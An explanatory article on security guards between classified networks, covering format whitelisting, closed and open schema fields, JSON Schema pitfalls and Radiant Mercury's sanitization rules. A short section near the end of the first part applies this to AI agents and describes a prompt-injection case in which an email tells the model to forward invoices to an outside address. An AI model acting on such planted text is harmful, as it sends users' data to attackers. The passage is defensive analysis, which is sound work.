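# Format whitelisting and schema validation as grounds for trusting security guards and AI agents

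## What a guard is and why message format matters to it

In computer security, a guard is a trusted device that sits between two networks of different classification and lets through only messages that pass set checks. Armed forces and intelligence services use guards because they keep secret and less secret work on separate networks but still need to move some information across, such as a ship's position from a secret chart to an allied headquarters. The first guards date from the late 1970s. One of them, the ACCAT guard, exported email from a classified system through a human reviewer. Guards such as the US Navy's Radiant Mercury handle rigidly formatted messages automatically and send much of the rest to a reviewer. They divide the work this way because what a machine can establish about a message depends largely on how the sender has to write it.

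### Domains, guards and firewalls

A guard connects security domains, each of which is a network or system run at one classification level under one security policy. Adam (2024), in the US Department of Defense slides *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, gives three examples: the department's NIPRnet, which carries unclassified traffic, its SIPRnet, which carries secret traffic, and a vehicle's internal data bus. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) also counts the internet as a domain, with no defined policy and unbounded risk. Engineers call the more trusted of two connected domains the high side and the other the low side.

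A guard is a type of cross-domain solution, the official US term for a system that gives access to data in another security domain or moves data between domains. In the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a cross-domain solution can be one device or several. Some only let a person at one desk view several networks, but a guard transfers data. NIST defines a guard as a gateway that connects systems under different security policies and that its owners trust to mediate what passes between them.

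The terms are looser in practice than in the glossary. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a product called a "guard" may lack some of the protections that a good cross-domain solution needs. *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), rejects the idea that a single appliance can eliminate the risk between two networks. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* describes the alternative as a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves. That correction is fair for anyone judging a whole installation, but the message check is still one stage of the pipeline, and format matters most at that stage.

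Like a guard, a firewall stands between networks, but it mainly decides which machines may reach which services. Adam describes a firewall as closing doors that normally stand open, and a cross-domain solution as opening a few that normally stay shut. A guard inspects the information inside the message. To do so, it ends the incoming connection, takes the message out, checks it, and sends it on over a new connection. Engineers call this a protocol break, and it stops an attack carried in the packets of the first connection from reaching the other side.

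Newer firewalls also inspect content, so a list of functions no longer cleanly separates them from guards. The remaining difference is that a guard must keep enforcing its policy while it is itself under attack. The Australian Cyber Security Centre treats such attacks as a separate threat, in which an attacker first degrades the checks or forces the device to fail insecurely, then sends a message that the checks would have stopped. Designers respond by keeping the software that must work correctly as small as they can and by separating the checker from the parts that handle network traffic, so that a fault in those parts cannot let data bypass it. If a component fails, the guard normally blocks everything until secure operation resumes. This can do harm, since blocking a warning may matter as much as leaking one, and the Centre accepts that an owner who needs availability above all may prefer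 an alarm and an alternative route.

### One sighting, written two ways

The US Navy has a standard format for reporting ships, which the Navy Center for Tactical Systems Interoperability's *Operational Specification for Over-the-Horizon Targeting Gold* (1999) lays down. A software vendor's help page, CATALYST's *OTHG vector file (TXT)*, explains how a contact report in that format works. It takes at least two lines, one that begins with CTC and identifies the contact, and one that begins with POS and gives its position and the time. Slashes separate the fields, and no line may run past 69 characters. A sender with nothing to put in an optional field leaves it empty but keeps the slash, so that every later field stays in its place. A simplified and invented report in the same manner might look like this:

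```
CTC/0147/CARGO
POS/041530Z/3554N/01459E/275/17
```

An officer typing into a chat window might report the same ship this way:

> Big grey freighter about twenty miles east of Malta this afternoon, heading west in a hurry. It's the one our man in the port office told us to watch for.

The two lines of code are a formatted message, which is made of fields whose order, type and permitted values are fixed in advance. The chat entry is free text, which is natural language in a message or field, limited at most in length and character set.

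A schema is a machine-readable description of a format's fields, their types and their permitted values. For the invented report, it would contain roughly the following.

| Field | Value in the report | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|
| Contact number | 0147 | 0001 to 9999 |
| Ship type | CARGO | CARGO, TANKER, FISHING, PASSENGER, WARSHIP, UNKNOWN |
| Day and time (UTC) | 041530Z | day 01 to 31, hour 00 to 23, minute 00 to 59 |
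| Latitude | 3554N | 0 to 90 degrees, minutes 00 to 59, N or S |
| Longitude | 01459E | 0 to 180 degrees, minutes 00 to 59, E or W |
| Course in degrees | 275 | 000 to 359 |
| Speed in knots | 17 | 00 to 60 |

Validation compares a message with its schema. The checker splits each line at the slashes, counts the fields, and checks every value against the right-hand column. A course of 275 passes, but 412 fails. The result is the same every time, and a person can reproduce it by hand. The format also supports policy rules. If the high side withholds sightings from a certain rectangle of sea, the checker can determine whether this ship was inside it with four numerical comparisons.

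Software can read a field without validating it. Merchant ships, for example, broadcast their position and course by radio in a binary format, and the U.S. Coast Guard Navigation Center publishes a table of the permitted values. The course field has 12 bits, so it can hold any number from 0 to 4095. Values from 0 to 3599 are tenths of a degree, 3600 means "not available", and the table rules out 3601 to 4095. Software that only reads the field will accept those last 495 values, while a validator will reject them.

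A machine can decide much less about the chat entry. It can count the characters, reject strange symbols and search for words on a list. The entry would probably pass all of those checks, even though its second sentence gives away an informant in a port office. A language model might well notice this, but it would make some errors, and nobody could confirm its verdict by looking up a value in a table.

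Even for the formatted version, validation does not show that the ship was really there or that the report should go out. The position 3554N 01459E is equally well formed whether it came from a passing ferry or from a sensor that people on the high side want to keep secret. Somebody has to decide beforehand that sightings of this type, with these fields, may cross. The format lets them decide this once for every message that fits the table.

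Real formats also tend to allow free text. In the software that CATALYST documents, the ship's course and speed go into remarks, along with the probability that the object is a ship at all. Course and speed are about as easy to check as any quantity, but remarks are the hardest part of the message to check. So someone has to look at each field of a "formatted" message type to know how much of it a guard can check.

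### Listing the good or searching for the bad

A guard that uses format whitelisting passes only messages that match a listed format. The opposite method passes messages unless they contain something on a list of known bad content, such as a virus signature, a code word or the marking "TOP SECRET". Official guidance strongly favors whitelisting. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wants all data flows blocked by default and all content validated "against a schema of known and expected traffic". New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, requires agencies to validate all data that passes through a content filter on systems at Confidential and above, and to block whatever fails.

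The argument for whitelisting is that it fails more safely when the list is incomplete, as every list is. A gap in a list of bad content lets something harmful through, quite possibly unnoticed, whereas a gap in a whitelist blocks something harmless and the sender complains. An attacker can also deliberately evade a list of bad content by misspelling a code word or altering a virus until no signature matches, but these changes only make the message less like anything on a whitelist.

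Guards still scan for known malware and forbidden phrases, and this second layer helps, particularly where a format has to admit complex files. *CWE 23*, an entry in a catalogue of software weaknesses, advises against relying exclusively on such searches. It also shows how narrow a good whitelist has to be. A field that expects a color should reject the word "boat", even though all its letters are acceptable. A schema that permits "any text up to 500 characters" is formally a whitelist, but it would let the remark about the port office through.

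### Assurance

The case for rigid formats rests on assurance, meaning grounds that can be examined for believing that a system enforces its policy even under attack. One of the definitions NIST collects describes assurance as a "measure of confidence", while several later ones describe it as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim, supported by credible evidence. The later wording is more useful because an operator's confidence is not evidence. Even a clean record is weak evidence, since a guard with no known leak in ten years may be sound, but it may also be that nobody tried very hard to defeat it or that nobody noticed a leak.

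An examiner can read the schema in the table above in a minute, check whether any row permits too much, and then test the guard with a course of 359, a course of 360 and no course at all. No comparable list exists for English sentences. The Australian Cyber Security Centre states that the more complex the data, the harder it is to gain confidence in the process that verifies it, and the greater the risk of leaking secrets or importing malware. Assurance therefore applies to a guard handling a particular message type. The same hardware can give strong grounds for trust when it handles position reports and rather poor grounds when it handles word-processor files.

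The schema is only part of the grounds for trusting a guard, because the code has to do what the schema requires. In *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake*, a paper from the US defense research agency DARPA, Bratus recommends generating the validation code from a machine-readable model of the data. He worries that two components will read the same message differently, for instance when it states its own size twice and the two values conflict. He cites Heartbleed as one result of this problem. In that 2014 flaw, a widely used encryption library relied on a length declared by the sender and sent back whatever came next in its memory. Testing has to cover the rest, and in the United States the NSA's National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office oversees it.

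### What can go wrong, and who sends it

A guard is meant to keep secrets from going out to a domain that has no right to them and harmful content from coming in. Early guards checked only outgoing data, and protection of the high side against incoming data came later. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes an attack that combines the two harms, in which someone on the low side sends malicious software up and then uses it to push secrets down the return path. A guard that checks one direction strictly and the other loosely therefore fails to protect even the strictly checked direction.

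Either harm may come from a careless, deceived or malicious sender. Which kind it is matters a great deal to someone judging how much a particular check is worth. The Australian guidance says the source of a threat is unlikely to matter because a cross-domain solution should withstand them all, which is sensible advice for a designer.

Careless leaks are the easy case for a guard. If an analyst attaches the wrong file or pastes a paragraph into the wrong window, the guard refuses it because it doesn't look like a position report. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that fixed formats include a dedicated field for the message's classification. This catches more of these mistakes, because the guard can compare the field with the classifications the destination is allowed to hold.

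A deceived sender is an honest user tricked into acting for someone else, for example by a forged request from a supposed colleague. The account and password are genuine, so identity checks do not help, and protection has to come from limits on what any message may contain. A malicious sender knows those limits and works within them. He can put a false classification in the label, or agree with an outside partner that a speed of 17 knots means yes and 18 means no. A strict format limits how much he can send this way but does not stop him entirely.

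### The same question for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that acts in several steps by calling tools. It might search a mailbox, look up a customer's record, and send a reply. Each tool call is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. It resembles a formatted message, with a function name and fields such as recipient, subject and body, which the developer describes in a schema. But much of what an agent reads is free text from strangers, which makes it vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in that text to divert the model from its user's task. For example, an email to be summarized may contain a line telling the reader to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. The model receives the user's request and the attacker's line as one stream of text, and it may act on the line. If it does, the agent is in the position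 of the deceived sender, using genuine credentials to send a message that a stranger chose. Both harms then occur, because the agent has accepted a hostile instruction and sent out the invoices.

A developer can place a schema check between an agent and its tools, much as an agency places a guard between two domains. The check will refuse a payment whose amount is not a number, but it will pass a $900 payment to an attacker's account if the account number is correctly formatted. If format makes a guard's decision checkable, does a schema do the same for an agent?

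## Writing a format that can be checked field by field

Whoever writes a message format for a guard starts with what the receiver needs. A headquarters that receives contact reports has to plot each ship and recognize it again in the next report, so it needs the ship's track number, type, position, course and speed, and the time. It does not need the name of the operator who typed the report. Isode's *Cross Domain Military Messaging* (2025), a white paper from a maker of military messaging software, applies the same test to a message's envelope. Isode leaves out the originator's address and the list of relays the message passed through, because the receiver does not need them and they could reveal internal details of the sending network.

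The author then limits each remaining field to the smallest finite set of values that the receiver can work with, and fixes the order of the fields, the length of each and how often any of them may repeat. Next, the author adds rules between fields, for example that a ship with no speed has no course. The guard must refuse every message that breaks any of these rules, including one that has everything required plus something extra.

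### Closed and open fields

Control AC-4(14) in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US government's catalogue of security controls, similarly calls for filters "requiring fully enumerated formats that restrict data structure and content" when information is transferred between security domains. NIST's examples include limits on file size and field length, a fixed character encoding, fields that hold only letters and digits, a ban on special characters, and validation against a schema. ATO Pathways reproduces a rule for gateways in cross-domain solutions that repeats the control and much of this list.

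The examples are less strict than the phrase "fully enumerated". An auditor who relied only on the examples could approve a format made almost entirely of 60-character text fields, even though nobody has enumerated what those fields can contain.

It is more useful to sort fields into closed and open ones. A closed field has a finite set of permitted values, small enough for a person to review as a list or a range. A course from 0 to 359 is closed because a reviewer can approve the whole range at once. An open field can hold free text, code, an address or any other value that nobody has reviewed in advance. A remark of up to 60 characters drawn from a set of 40 is open because it has about 10^96 possible values, a finite number but far too many to review.

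The same field can be closed at one site and open at another. Isode's guard can restrict recipients to an exact list of addresses, any address at a listed domain, or any address at a subdomain of a listed domain. The exact list makes the field closed, while the other two settings let a sender invent the part before the @ sign. Email programs also show a name beside the address, and that name may be an open field even when the address is exact. Isode therefore offers a rule that matches name and address together, so that "Commander" passes and "Someone Else" at the same address does not.

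NIST has further controls for formats that mix the two kinds. AC-4(13) has the system split a message into parts so that each can have its own rule, and AC-4(9) allows human review where the decision can't be fully automated. Both controls are easier to apply when the author keeps all the prose in one field.

### A contact report in JSON Schema

JSON is a common text format for structured data, where a message consists of named values inside braces. JSON Schema is a language for describing which JSON values are acceptable. Dusseault, Wright and Andrews (2026), in *JSON Schema*, treat a schema as a description of a set, and every input is either inside the set or outside it. The largest possible set contains all well-formed JSON, and the smallest is empty.

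The following invented schema describes the contact report from the previous section, with a few changes to the fields.

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "track":    {"type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 9999},
    "category": {"enum": ["CARGO", "TANKER", "FISHING", "PASSENGER",
                          "WARSHIP", "TUG", "YACHT", "UNKNOWN"]},
    "lat":      {"type": "integer", "minimum": -90000, "maximum": 90000},
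    "lon":      {"type": "integer", "minimum": -180000, "maximum": 179999},
    "time":     {"type": "string", "maxLength": 7,
                 "pattern": "^(0[1-9]|[12][0-9]|3[01])([01][0-9]|2[0-3])[0-5][0-9]Z$"},
    "course":   {"type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 359},
    "speed":    {"type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 60},
    "remarks":  {"type": "string", "maxLength": 60,
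                 "pattern": "^[A-Z0-9 .,-]*$"}
  },
  "required": ["track", "category", "lat", "lon", "time",
               "course", "speed", "remarks"],
  "additionalProperties": false,
  "if":   {"properties": {"speed":  {"const": 0}}},
  "then": {"properties": {"course": {"const": 0}}}
}
```

Latitude and longitude are whole numbers of thousandths of a degree, and one step of latitude is about 110 meters. Longitude stops at 179999 because 180 degrees east and 180 degrees west are the same line, and each place needs only one spelling. The time is the day, hour and minute, two digits each, followed by Z for UTC. Remarks may contain only the capital letters A to Z, digits, spaces, full stops, commas and hyphens. The remarks field is required but may be empty, so there is also only one way to write "no remark". The last two lines are the rule between fields, which requires a ship with a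 speed of 0 to have a course of 0.

The freighter off Malta now looks like this:

```json
{"track": 147, "category": "CARGO", "lat": 35900, "lon": 14983,
 "time": "041530Z", "course": 275, "speed": 17, "remarks": ""}
```

Seven of the eight fields are closed, but the remarks field is open, and no setting in the schema can close it. For example, the remark "TIP FROM OUR MAN IN THE PORT OFFICE" passes because it is 35 characters long and uses only permitted characters.

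A programmer in a hurry might have written a looser schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "track":    {"type": "integer"},
    "category": {"type": "string",
                 "pattern": "CARGO|TANKER|FISHING|PASSENGER|WARSHIP|TUG|YACHT|UNKNOWN"},
    "lat":      {"type": "number"},
    "lon":      {"type": "number"},
    "time":     {"type": "string", "pattern": "[0-9]{6}Z"},
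    "course":   {"type": "number", "minimum": 0},
    "speed":    {"type": "number", "minimum": 0},
    "remarks":  {"type": "string"}
  },
  "required": ["track", "category", "lat", "lon", "time"]
}
```

It names the same fields and accepts every report that the tight version accepts, so a test with ordinary traffic would show no difference between the two. It also accepts this message, which the tight version refuses on five counts:

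```json
{"track": 147, "category": "CARGO, SEEN BY OUR MAN IN THE PORT OFFICE",
 "lat": 35900, "lon": 14983.0417153, "time": "041530Z, call back 041900Z",
 "course": 635, "speed": 17, "remarks": "", "source": "port office"}
```

### Where schemas leak

The "source" field gets through because, according to the JSON Schema guide, JSON Schema allows unlisted properties by default and rejects them only if additionalProperties is set to false. Allowing them suits web services, where old software should tolerate new fields, but a guard needs to reject any field the schema doesn't list.

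The sentences inside "category" and "time" pass validation because a pattern needs to match only part of the string. Regular expressions "are not implicitly anchored" under the specification text in *jsonschema validation*, so the word CARGO anywhere in the field is enough. Putting ^ at the start of the pattern and $ at the end anchors it, so that it must match the whole string. *Basic Types*, a formal description of the language, gives the example of an email pattern that permits only letters before the @ sign. With both anchors, the pattern accepts "adam@gmail.com" and rejects "g42s@gmail.com".

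Even an anchored pattern can behave differently across validators. The specification recommends JavaScript's pattern rules, but in Python a dollar sign also matches just before a final line break. A validator that uses Python's rules might therefore accept a remark that ends in a line break, a character outside the permitted 40. The time field avoids this problem because it allows at most seven characters, and a line break would be the eighth.

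The longitude has seven spare digits, which the sender can set however he likes. JSON Schema's validation specification (2022) does not limit the size of a number or the length of its decimal part. It also permits the nul character in strings, so the loose remarks field accepts it. Many programs written in C treat that character as the end of the text, so they might log only the part of a remark before it, while other software delivers the whole remark.

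A course of 635 degrees is the same direction as 275 degrees, plus a full turn. Without a maximum, every direction can be written as infinitely many numbers, and a sender can signal something by choosing among them. The tight schema removes these duplicates but not the ones that JSON itself allows. For example, 17, 17.0 and 1.7e1 are the same number in JSON, and the eight fields can appear in 40,320 orders. Dusseault and colleagues place differences in spacing and in how numbers are written outside the scope of the language. They also leave behavior undefined when a message contains the same field name twice, and two programs may well pick different values in that case.

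A schema cannot fix this, so the guard has to do it in code. It rejects duplicate names while reading, then builds a new message from the values it has checked, in one fixed order and spelling, so the sender's original text never crosses. XML, an older format that marks data with named tags, has more places where unchecked data can sit. *Sounding the &lt;DANGER/&gt; signal* (2019), an essay against a US Navy mandate for XML, lists comments, processing instructions and references to outside documents among them, and says that attackers have exploited all of these features. The essay is a polemic for simpler formats such as JSON, but this point is hard to dispute.

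JSON Schema's "format" keyword, which labels a string as a date or an email address, for example, looks like a check but may not be enforced. Dusseault and colleagues describe it as mainly an annotation that software can choose whether to enforce, so a validator can accept "next Tuesday" in a field labelled as a date. A schema author who wants a date needs a pattern, or a validator known to enforce the keyword.

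Designers also like to add an extension field so that later versions can carry new data without a schema change. Nobody can review its contents in advance, so it is an open field by design. The alternative is to publish a new version of the format whenever needs change. The US military does this with its main text format, issuing a new version on 31 March each year, according to the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-6040 (NOTICE 1)* (2003). Each new version makes work for everyone who maintains a guard, but it also means that a reviewer has to approve each new field.

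JSON Schema is widely used but not fully settled. According to the *JSON Schema Working Group Charter* (2026) of the IETF, the internet standards body, the language has at least five drafts, none of which the IETF has published as a standard. In their August 2026 draft, Dusseault and colleagues warn implementers not to adopt it in place of the versions already in use. Anyone who relies on a schema for assurance should therefore stick to one edition of the language and one validator, and test the two together.

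### Formats in military use

MIL-STD-6040 defines the United States Message Text Format (USMTF), which separates fields with slashes, much as the invented report did. *XML-Native Constraint Evaluation* (Cokus, Costello and colleagues, 2004) describes the family of formats it belongs to as having about 600 message types and over 6,000 data types, agreed among more than 70 nations. Fields make up a set, sets make up a segment, and a message is the largest kind of segment. In the invented report, the line that begins with POS would be a set and 275 a field within it. The standard fixes the order of the parts and specifies which ones a sender may omit or repeat.

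Such a standard is too loose for a guard to rely on alone. *USMTF XML Schema Design*, a project page on translating USMTF into XML, calls the official definitions "necessarily broad" because many missions share them, and requires each implementation to add a narrower schema. For military email, Isode's *MMHS Application Profile* (2023) treats the schema as an "outer bound" on what may cross, and the site adds rules that block elements it does not need. The guard's assurance therefore depends on a second format that someone at each crossing has to write inside the official one.

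These standards also include fields meant for prose. USMTF's general administrative message has a narrative set, NARR, beside its sets for the subject and the references, and OTH-Gold, the Navy's ship-reporting format, has remarks lines. An open field can also hold a whole formatted message. Isode's sample XML message puts a unit position report, with entries such as 54N010E, inside a single plain-text element. A schema that checks only the outer XML would also accept that element if it held ordinary prose. To benefit from the inner format, the guard has to extract the report and check it against a separate schema. Isode's profile helps by distinguishing plain text from message text formats, so a site can treat them differently.

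Tactical radio networks use binary formats to save capacity. Link 16, which connects allied aircraft and ships, defines each field by its position and width in bits. *Ersatz MIL-STD-6016*, an unofficial reference to be used with caution, lists the time slot number in the network's transmission schedule as a 17-bit field that runs from 0 to 98,303. Seventeen bits can hold 131,072 values, so a quarter of them are surplus, like the top values of the merchant ships' course field. Link 16 can also carry text messages, as can the Variable Message Format (VMF) that ground forces use.

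The Department of Defense limits access to the USMTF standard to US agencies and their contractors, and Wikipedia's *Variable Message Format* reports a similar restriction on VMF, except for its header. Few people besides official evaluators can therefore examine the field definitions and judge whether they give grounds for trust.

### Describing formats that are not XML or JSON

XML Schema and JSON Schema cannot directly describe a slash-separated line or a 12-bit number. A developer could write a custom program to read each format, but a reviewer would then have to study the program to learn what the format permits. The Data Format Description Language (DFDL) lets the developer write a description instead. *Data Format Description Language (DFDL) v1.0 Specification* (Beckerle and Hanson, 2021) defines the current version. Beckerle's employer, Owl Cyber Defense, makes cross-domain products.

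DFDL takes a subset of XML Schema and adds notes on how the data looks as characters or bits. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data Format Description Language (DFDL) v1.0 Specification* (2024), which made the language an international standard, lists encodings, delimiters, lengths, alignment and number forms among the things the notes can express. The course field that merchant ships broadcast, with its 12 bits and its highest legal value of 3600, might look like this in DFDL:

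```xml
<xs:element name="course" dfdl:representation="binary"
            dfdl:lengthKind="explicit" dfdl:length="12"
            dfdl:lengthUnits="bits">
  <xs:simpleType>
    <xs:restriction base="xs:unsignedInt">
      <xs:maxInclusive value="3600"/>
    </xs:restriction>
  </xs:simpleType>
</xs:element>
```

The "dfdl" settings specify how the software finds the number, and the restriction is an ordinary XML Schema limit on its value. For a text format, the author would replace the bit length with a delimiter such as the slash. The software uses the description to turn the raw message into a tree of named values, which the guard can check like any other structured data. It can also use the same description to write the checked values back out in the original format, so the guard can send a fresh copy here as well.

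The author still has to make sure that the limit is enforced. A DFDL processor can extract a value of 4000 from those 12 bits without reporting an error unless somebody has switched on validation or written the limit as an assertion. Two products also may not accept the same description, because they can support different parts of the specification. IBM's *Data Format Description Language (DFDL)* notes that IBM's implementation lacks some features.

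### Type, value, consistency and truth

People who say that a message is "valid" may have any of four checks in mind.

| What is checked | A contact report that fails | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Type | The speed is "fast" | Almost any schema |
| Permitted value | The course is 412 | A schema with lists and ranges |
| Consistency between fields | The speed is 0 and the course is 275 | A schema with conditions, or a separate set of rules |
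| Truth | The ship was never there | Evidence from outside the message |

The loose schema mostly checked types, while the tight one also checked values and contained one consistency rule. Schema languages are weaker on consistency because they mostly examine one part of a message at a time. JSON Schema can require a certain course when the speed is 0, but it has no standard way to require that one number in a message exceed another. If a report gives an area's northern and southern edges, extra code would be needed to check that the northern edge is north of the southern one.

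Long before XML, the military text formats had a separate language for such rules, called Structural Notation. MITRE, a US government research contractor, designed it around 1980. Each rule constrains the message, sometimes under a condition. For example, a certain set may occur fewer than three times if another field has the value XYZ. Cokus and colleagues hoped to move these rules into XML Schema but found that many of them relate parts of a message that are far apart in its structure, which XML Schema cannot easily express. *Transforming Military Command and Control Information Exchange*, another MITRE paper, likewise concludes that XML Schema covers the basic grammar of the messages but not these constraints. The team built a separate rule checker.

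Two problems in their account matter to anyone who writes such rules for a guard. First, the old notation was so terse that operational staff often disagreed about what a rule meant, and programmers implemented the same rule in different ways. Second, if a rule refers to a part of the message that is absent, the checker evaluates the rule as null, rather than true or false, and the message passes it. This is sensible for ordinary message processing, where many parts are optional, but at a guard it could let a sender get around a rule by leaving out the part it depends on. In the tight schema, a report without a course would likewise satisfy the rule about stationary ships, and is rejected only because of the list of required fields.

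A schema cannot check whether a report is true. Dusseault and colleagues forbid a validator to accept or reject a message on any grounds other than the schema and the message itself. This keeps the result repeatable, but it also means the validator cannot check whether a reported ship is really there. Extra software can compare a report with a chart, to find ships on dry land, or with earlier reports, to find a freighter reported off Malta at 15:30 and off Gibraltar at 16:00. These comparisons catch impossible reports, but not a false report that puts an imaginary ship in a plausible place.

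The receiver has to rely on the sender for that, and changing the format can make it harder to know who the sender was. A digital signature is valid only for the exact form of the original message, so Isode's conversion to XML invalidates it. Isode recommends that the sending gateway verify the signature before conversion and that the receiving gateway sign the new message. The final reader can then confirm which gateway the report came through but has to trust that gateway to have verified who wrote it.

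## How Radiant Mercury sanitizes and releases a formatted message

A contact report that passes validation may still reveal too much to release, for example because the ship's exact position shows how good the sensor is. A guard that could only pass or refuse messages would have to refuse the report, and the ally would never hear about the ship. Radiant Mercury instead sanitizes each formatted message, removing, rounding or replacing field values so that the message may go to a less trusted domain. It then checks the result against a separate set of release rules, which the message must pass before it leaves.

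### The system and its public description

Lockheed Martin developed Radiant Mercury in 1992 and was deploying its fourth generation by 2015 (Lockheed Martin, 2015). A contract announced in 2009 covered support for 483 systems worldwide (Lockheed Martin, 2009). The U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2012), which justified part of the research budget for fiscal year 2013, gives over 420 sites and 660 fielded systems. The Navy's exhibit of the same title (2013) gives over 800 systems. Both exhibits list these figures under performance metrics, as part of what the program is supposed to provide, so they show only its rough scale. Users included the Air Force's early warning program, the Army's program for tracking friendly forces, and the Navy's main command and control system.

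Later official statements are mostly about money. According to the U.S. Navy's exhibit of the same title (2018), central funding ended in fiscal year 2018, and programs that use Radiant Mercury now pay for it through a surcharge on new orders and an annual fee for each system in operation. In February 2025, the estimated value of Lockheed Martin's support contract rose from $92.2 million to $104.2 million, according to a contract announcement reproduced in Defense Daily's *Contract Award*. The contract covers maintenance and modernization, and its current option period runs to September 2029. The newest order under it in HigherGov's *N0003919D0006-N6600125F0870*, a page of federal contract records, dates from August 2025 and was due to run until the end of March 2026, so the Navy was still paying to keep the system up to date long after it stopped publishing how many there were.

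These documents give little detail about how the system works. *Automatic information sanitizer* (Brown, Marso and Savage, 2002), a patent application, describes a similar system in detail but never names Radiant Mercury. Three clues suggest that the two systems are the same. The inventors call their message module "Message Analysis and Generation", or MAG, and the U.S. Navy lists a "Message Analysis Generator (MAG)" among Radiant Mercury's components. The inventors lived near Denver, where Lockheed Martin develops Radiant Mercury. The application and the exhibits also use the same vocabulary of sanitizing, downgrading and transliterating. If so, the application shows Radiant Mercury's design as of about 2001. The Navy has since moved the software to a new operating system, so some details have probably changed.

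### From raw text to named values

In this design, an input module handles the sending network's protocol and assembles the complete message from its segments. MAG turns the message into named values, and a processor applies the sanitization rules to them. An output guard then tests the result against the release rules. If the message passes, the downgrader moves it to a directory, and the output module sends it from there using the receiving network's protocol.

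MAG's program code contains no details of any particular format. It reads them from a stored specification, which has the shape of a tree. The top entry describes the whole message, the entries below it describe lines or groups of data, and the lowest ones describe single fields or parts of fields. For each entry, MAG does the following:

1. It isolates the text that belongs to the entry, using delimiters and lengths.
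2. It checks this text against the entry's limits, for example on length and permitted characters.
3. If the entry calls for a value, it converts the text into one.
4. It moves to the entry's first child and repeats the procedure. When an entry has no children, it moves to the next entry at the same level, and when there are none left it climbs back up, until it returns to the top.

In the invented report from the first section, the position line was `POS/041530Z/3554N/01459E/275/17`. MAG would isolate this line and split it at the slashes. It might then divide 041530Z into day, hour and minute before moving on to the latitude. The result is a list of names and values, such as a course of 275, that no longer depends on the slashes.

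MAG builds each part of the outgoing message from the checked values it stored, following the receiver's specification, and then checks the result against that specification's limits. The receiver may need a different format from the sender. In the application's example, a text message leaves as binary data, without the time of intercept it contained on arrival. As with DFDL, a new format requires a new description but usually no new software.

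Keeping the format in a separate file makes assurance harder, though. Most limits in a specification are optional, and if the author leaves one out, MAG typically skips that check. Brown and colleagues also see an advantage in the fact that staff can usually edit a specification file to fix the problem when a source system breaks the rules of its format. This allows messages to continue through the guard, but an edit that accepts the faulty messages also widens the whitelist. An examiner therefore has to read the specification files the site currently uses, because the official standard may be stricter.

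### Different rules for different recipients

The processor first performs tasks that apply to every message from a given source, such as discarding contacts outside the current area of interest or correcting a misspelled value. It then makes a copy for each group of recipients with the same permissions and applies that group's rules to the copy. One sighting can produce a detailed report for American ships and a vaguer one for NATO. According to Shephard Media's *US Navy awards Radiant Mercury support contract*, Radiant Mercury supports simultaneous flows to hundreds of channels, so a large site may have many rules to keep correct.

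Each rule has the form "if this condition holds, take this action". A condition can ask whether a field exists, whether its text contains a certain string, how its number compares with a limit, or whether a position lies inside a given area. Operators can combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not". The actions include these:

| Action | What it could do to a contact report |
|---|---|
| Delete the contact | Withhold every warship |
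| Delete a field | Remove the course |
| Delete all free text | Remove the remarks |
| Keep only listed fields | Keep the category and position and delete everything else |
| Round a value | Give the position to a tenth of a degree |
| Replace a value | Change TUG to UNKNOWN |
| Send the message to an operator | Hold a report that the rules do not cover |

A rule that deletes named fields and a rule that keeps only listed fields may give the same result until the message format changes. Suppose a new version of the format adds a field for the sensor that made the sighting, and the site updates its specification but not its rules. A rule that deletes the course and remarks will let the sensor field through, while a rule that keeps only the category and position will remove it. The second rule is a whitelist of fields, and it fails safely for the same reason as a whitelist of messages. The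 processor can also search the whole message for "dirty words" such as code names, but this search relies on a list of bad content and has the weaknesses of such lists.

Rules are harder to review when they use stored values or counters. The processor can store a value from one message, retrieve it for another, and increment a counter with each message. An operator could use these actions to give every ship a new track number for allied use and keep it the same across reports. This hides the internal numbering, but the output then depends on earlier messages, so a reviewer can no longer predict it from the rule and the current message alone.

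### One contact report, start to finish

Assume that a site's security guidance lets an ally know where merchant ships are to the nearest tenth of a degree, but forbids remarks and any sighting of a warship. An operator turns this into three sanitization rules:

1. If the category is WARSHIP, delete the contact.
2. If there is text in the remarks, delete it.
3. If there is a latitude or longitude, round it to the nearest 100.

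The schema in the previous section gives positions in thousandths of a degree, so 100 is a tenth of a degree. These two reports arrive:

```json
{"track": 147, "category": "CARGO", "lat": 35900, "lon": 14983,
 "time": "041530Z", "course": 275, "speed": 17,
 "remarks": "TIP FROM OUR MAN IN THE PORT OFFICE"}

{"track": 148, "category": "WARSHIP", "lat": 36212, "lon": 15347,
 "time": "041531Z", "course": 90, "speed": 22, "remarks": ""}
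```

The warship disappears under rule 1. The freighter remains, in this form:

```json
{"track": 147, "category": "CARGO", "lat": 35900, "lon": 15000,
 "time": "041530Z", "course": 275, "speed": 17, "remarks": ""}
```

Rule 2 emptied the remarks field, which stays in the message because the schema requires it. Rule 3 rounded the longitude from 14983 to 15000, which moved the ship's reported position about 1.5 kilometers east. The latitude was already a multiple of 100, so it did not change. The ally can locate the freighter to within a box about 11 kilometers north to south and 9 kilometers east to west.

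The output guard has its own rules, which describe an acceptable report without saying how to produce one:

| Release rule | The freighter's report |
|---|---|
| The category is CARGO, TANKER, FISHING, PASSENGER, TUG, YACHT or UNKNOWN | CARGO passes |
| Latitude and longitude are multiples of 100 | 35900 and 15000 pass |
| The remarks are empty | Passes |

A real message would also have a header and a classification marking. The application's output guard checks that both are correct and that the message is at the right level for the channel and its recipients.

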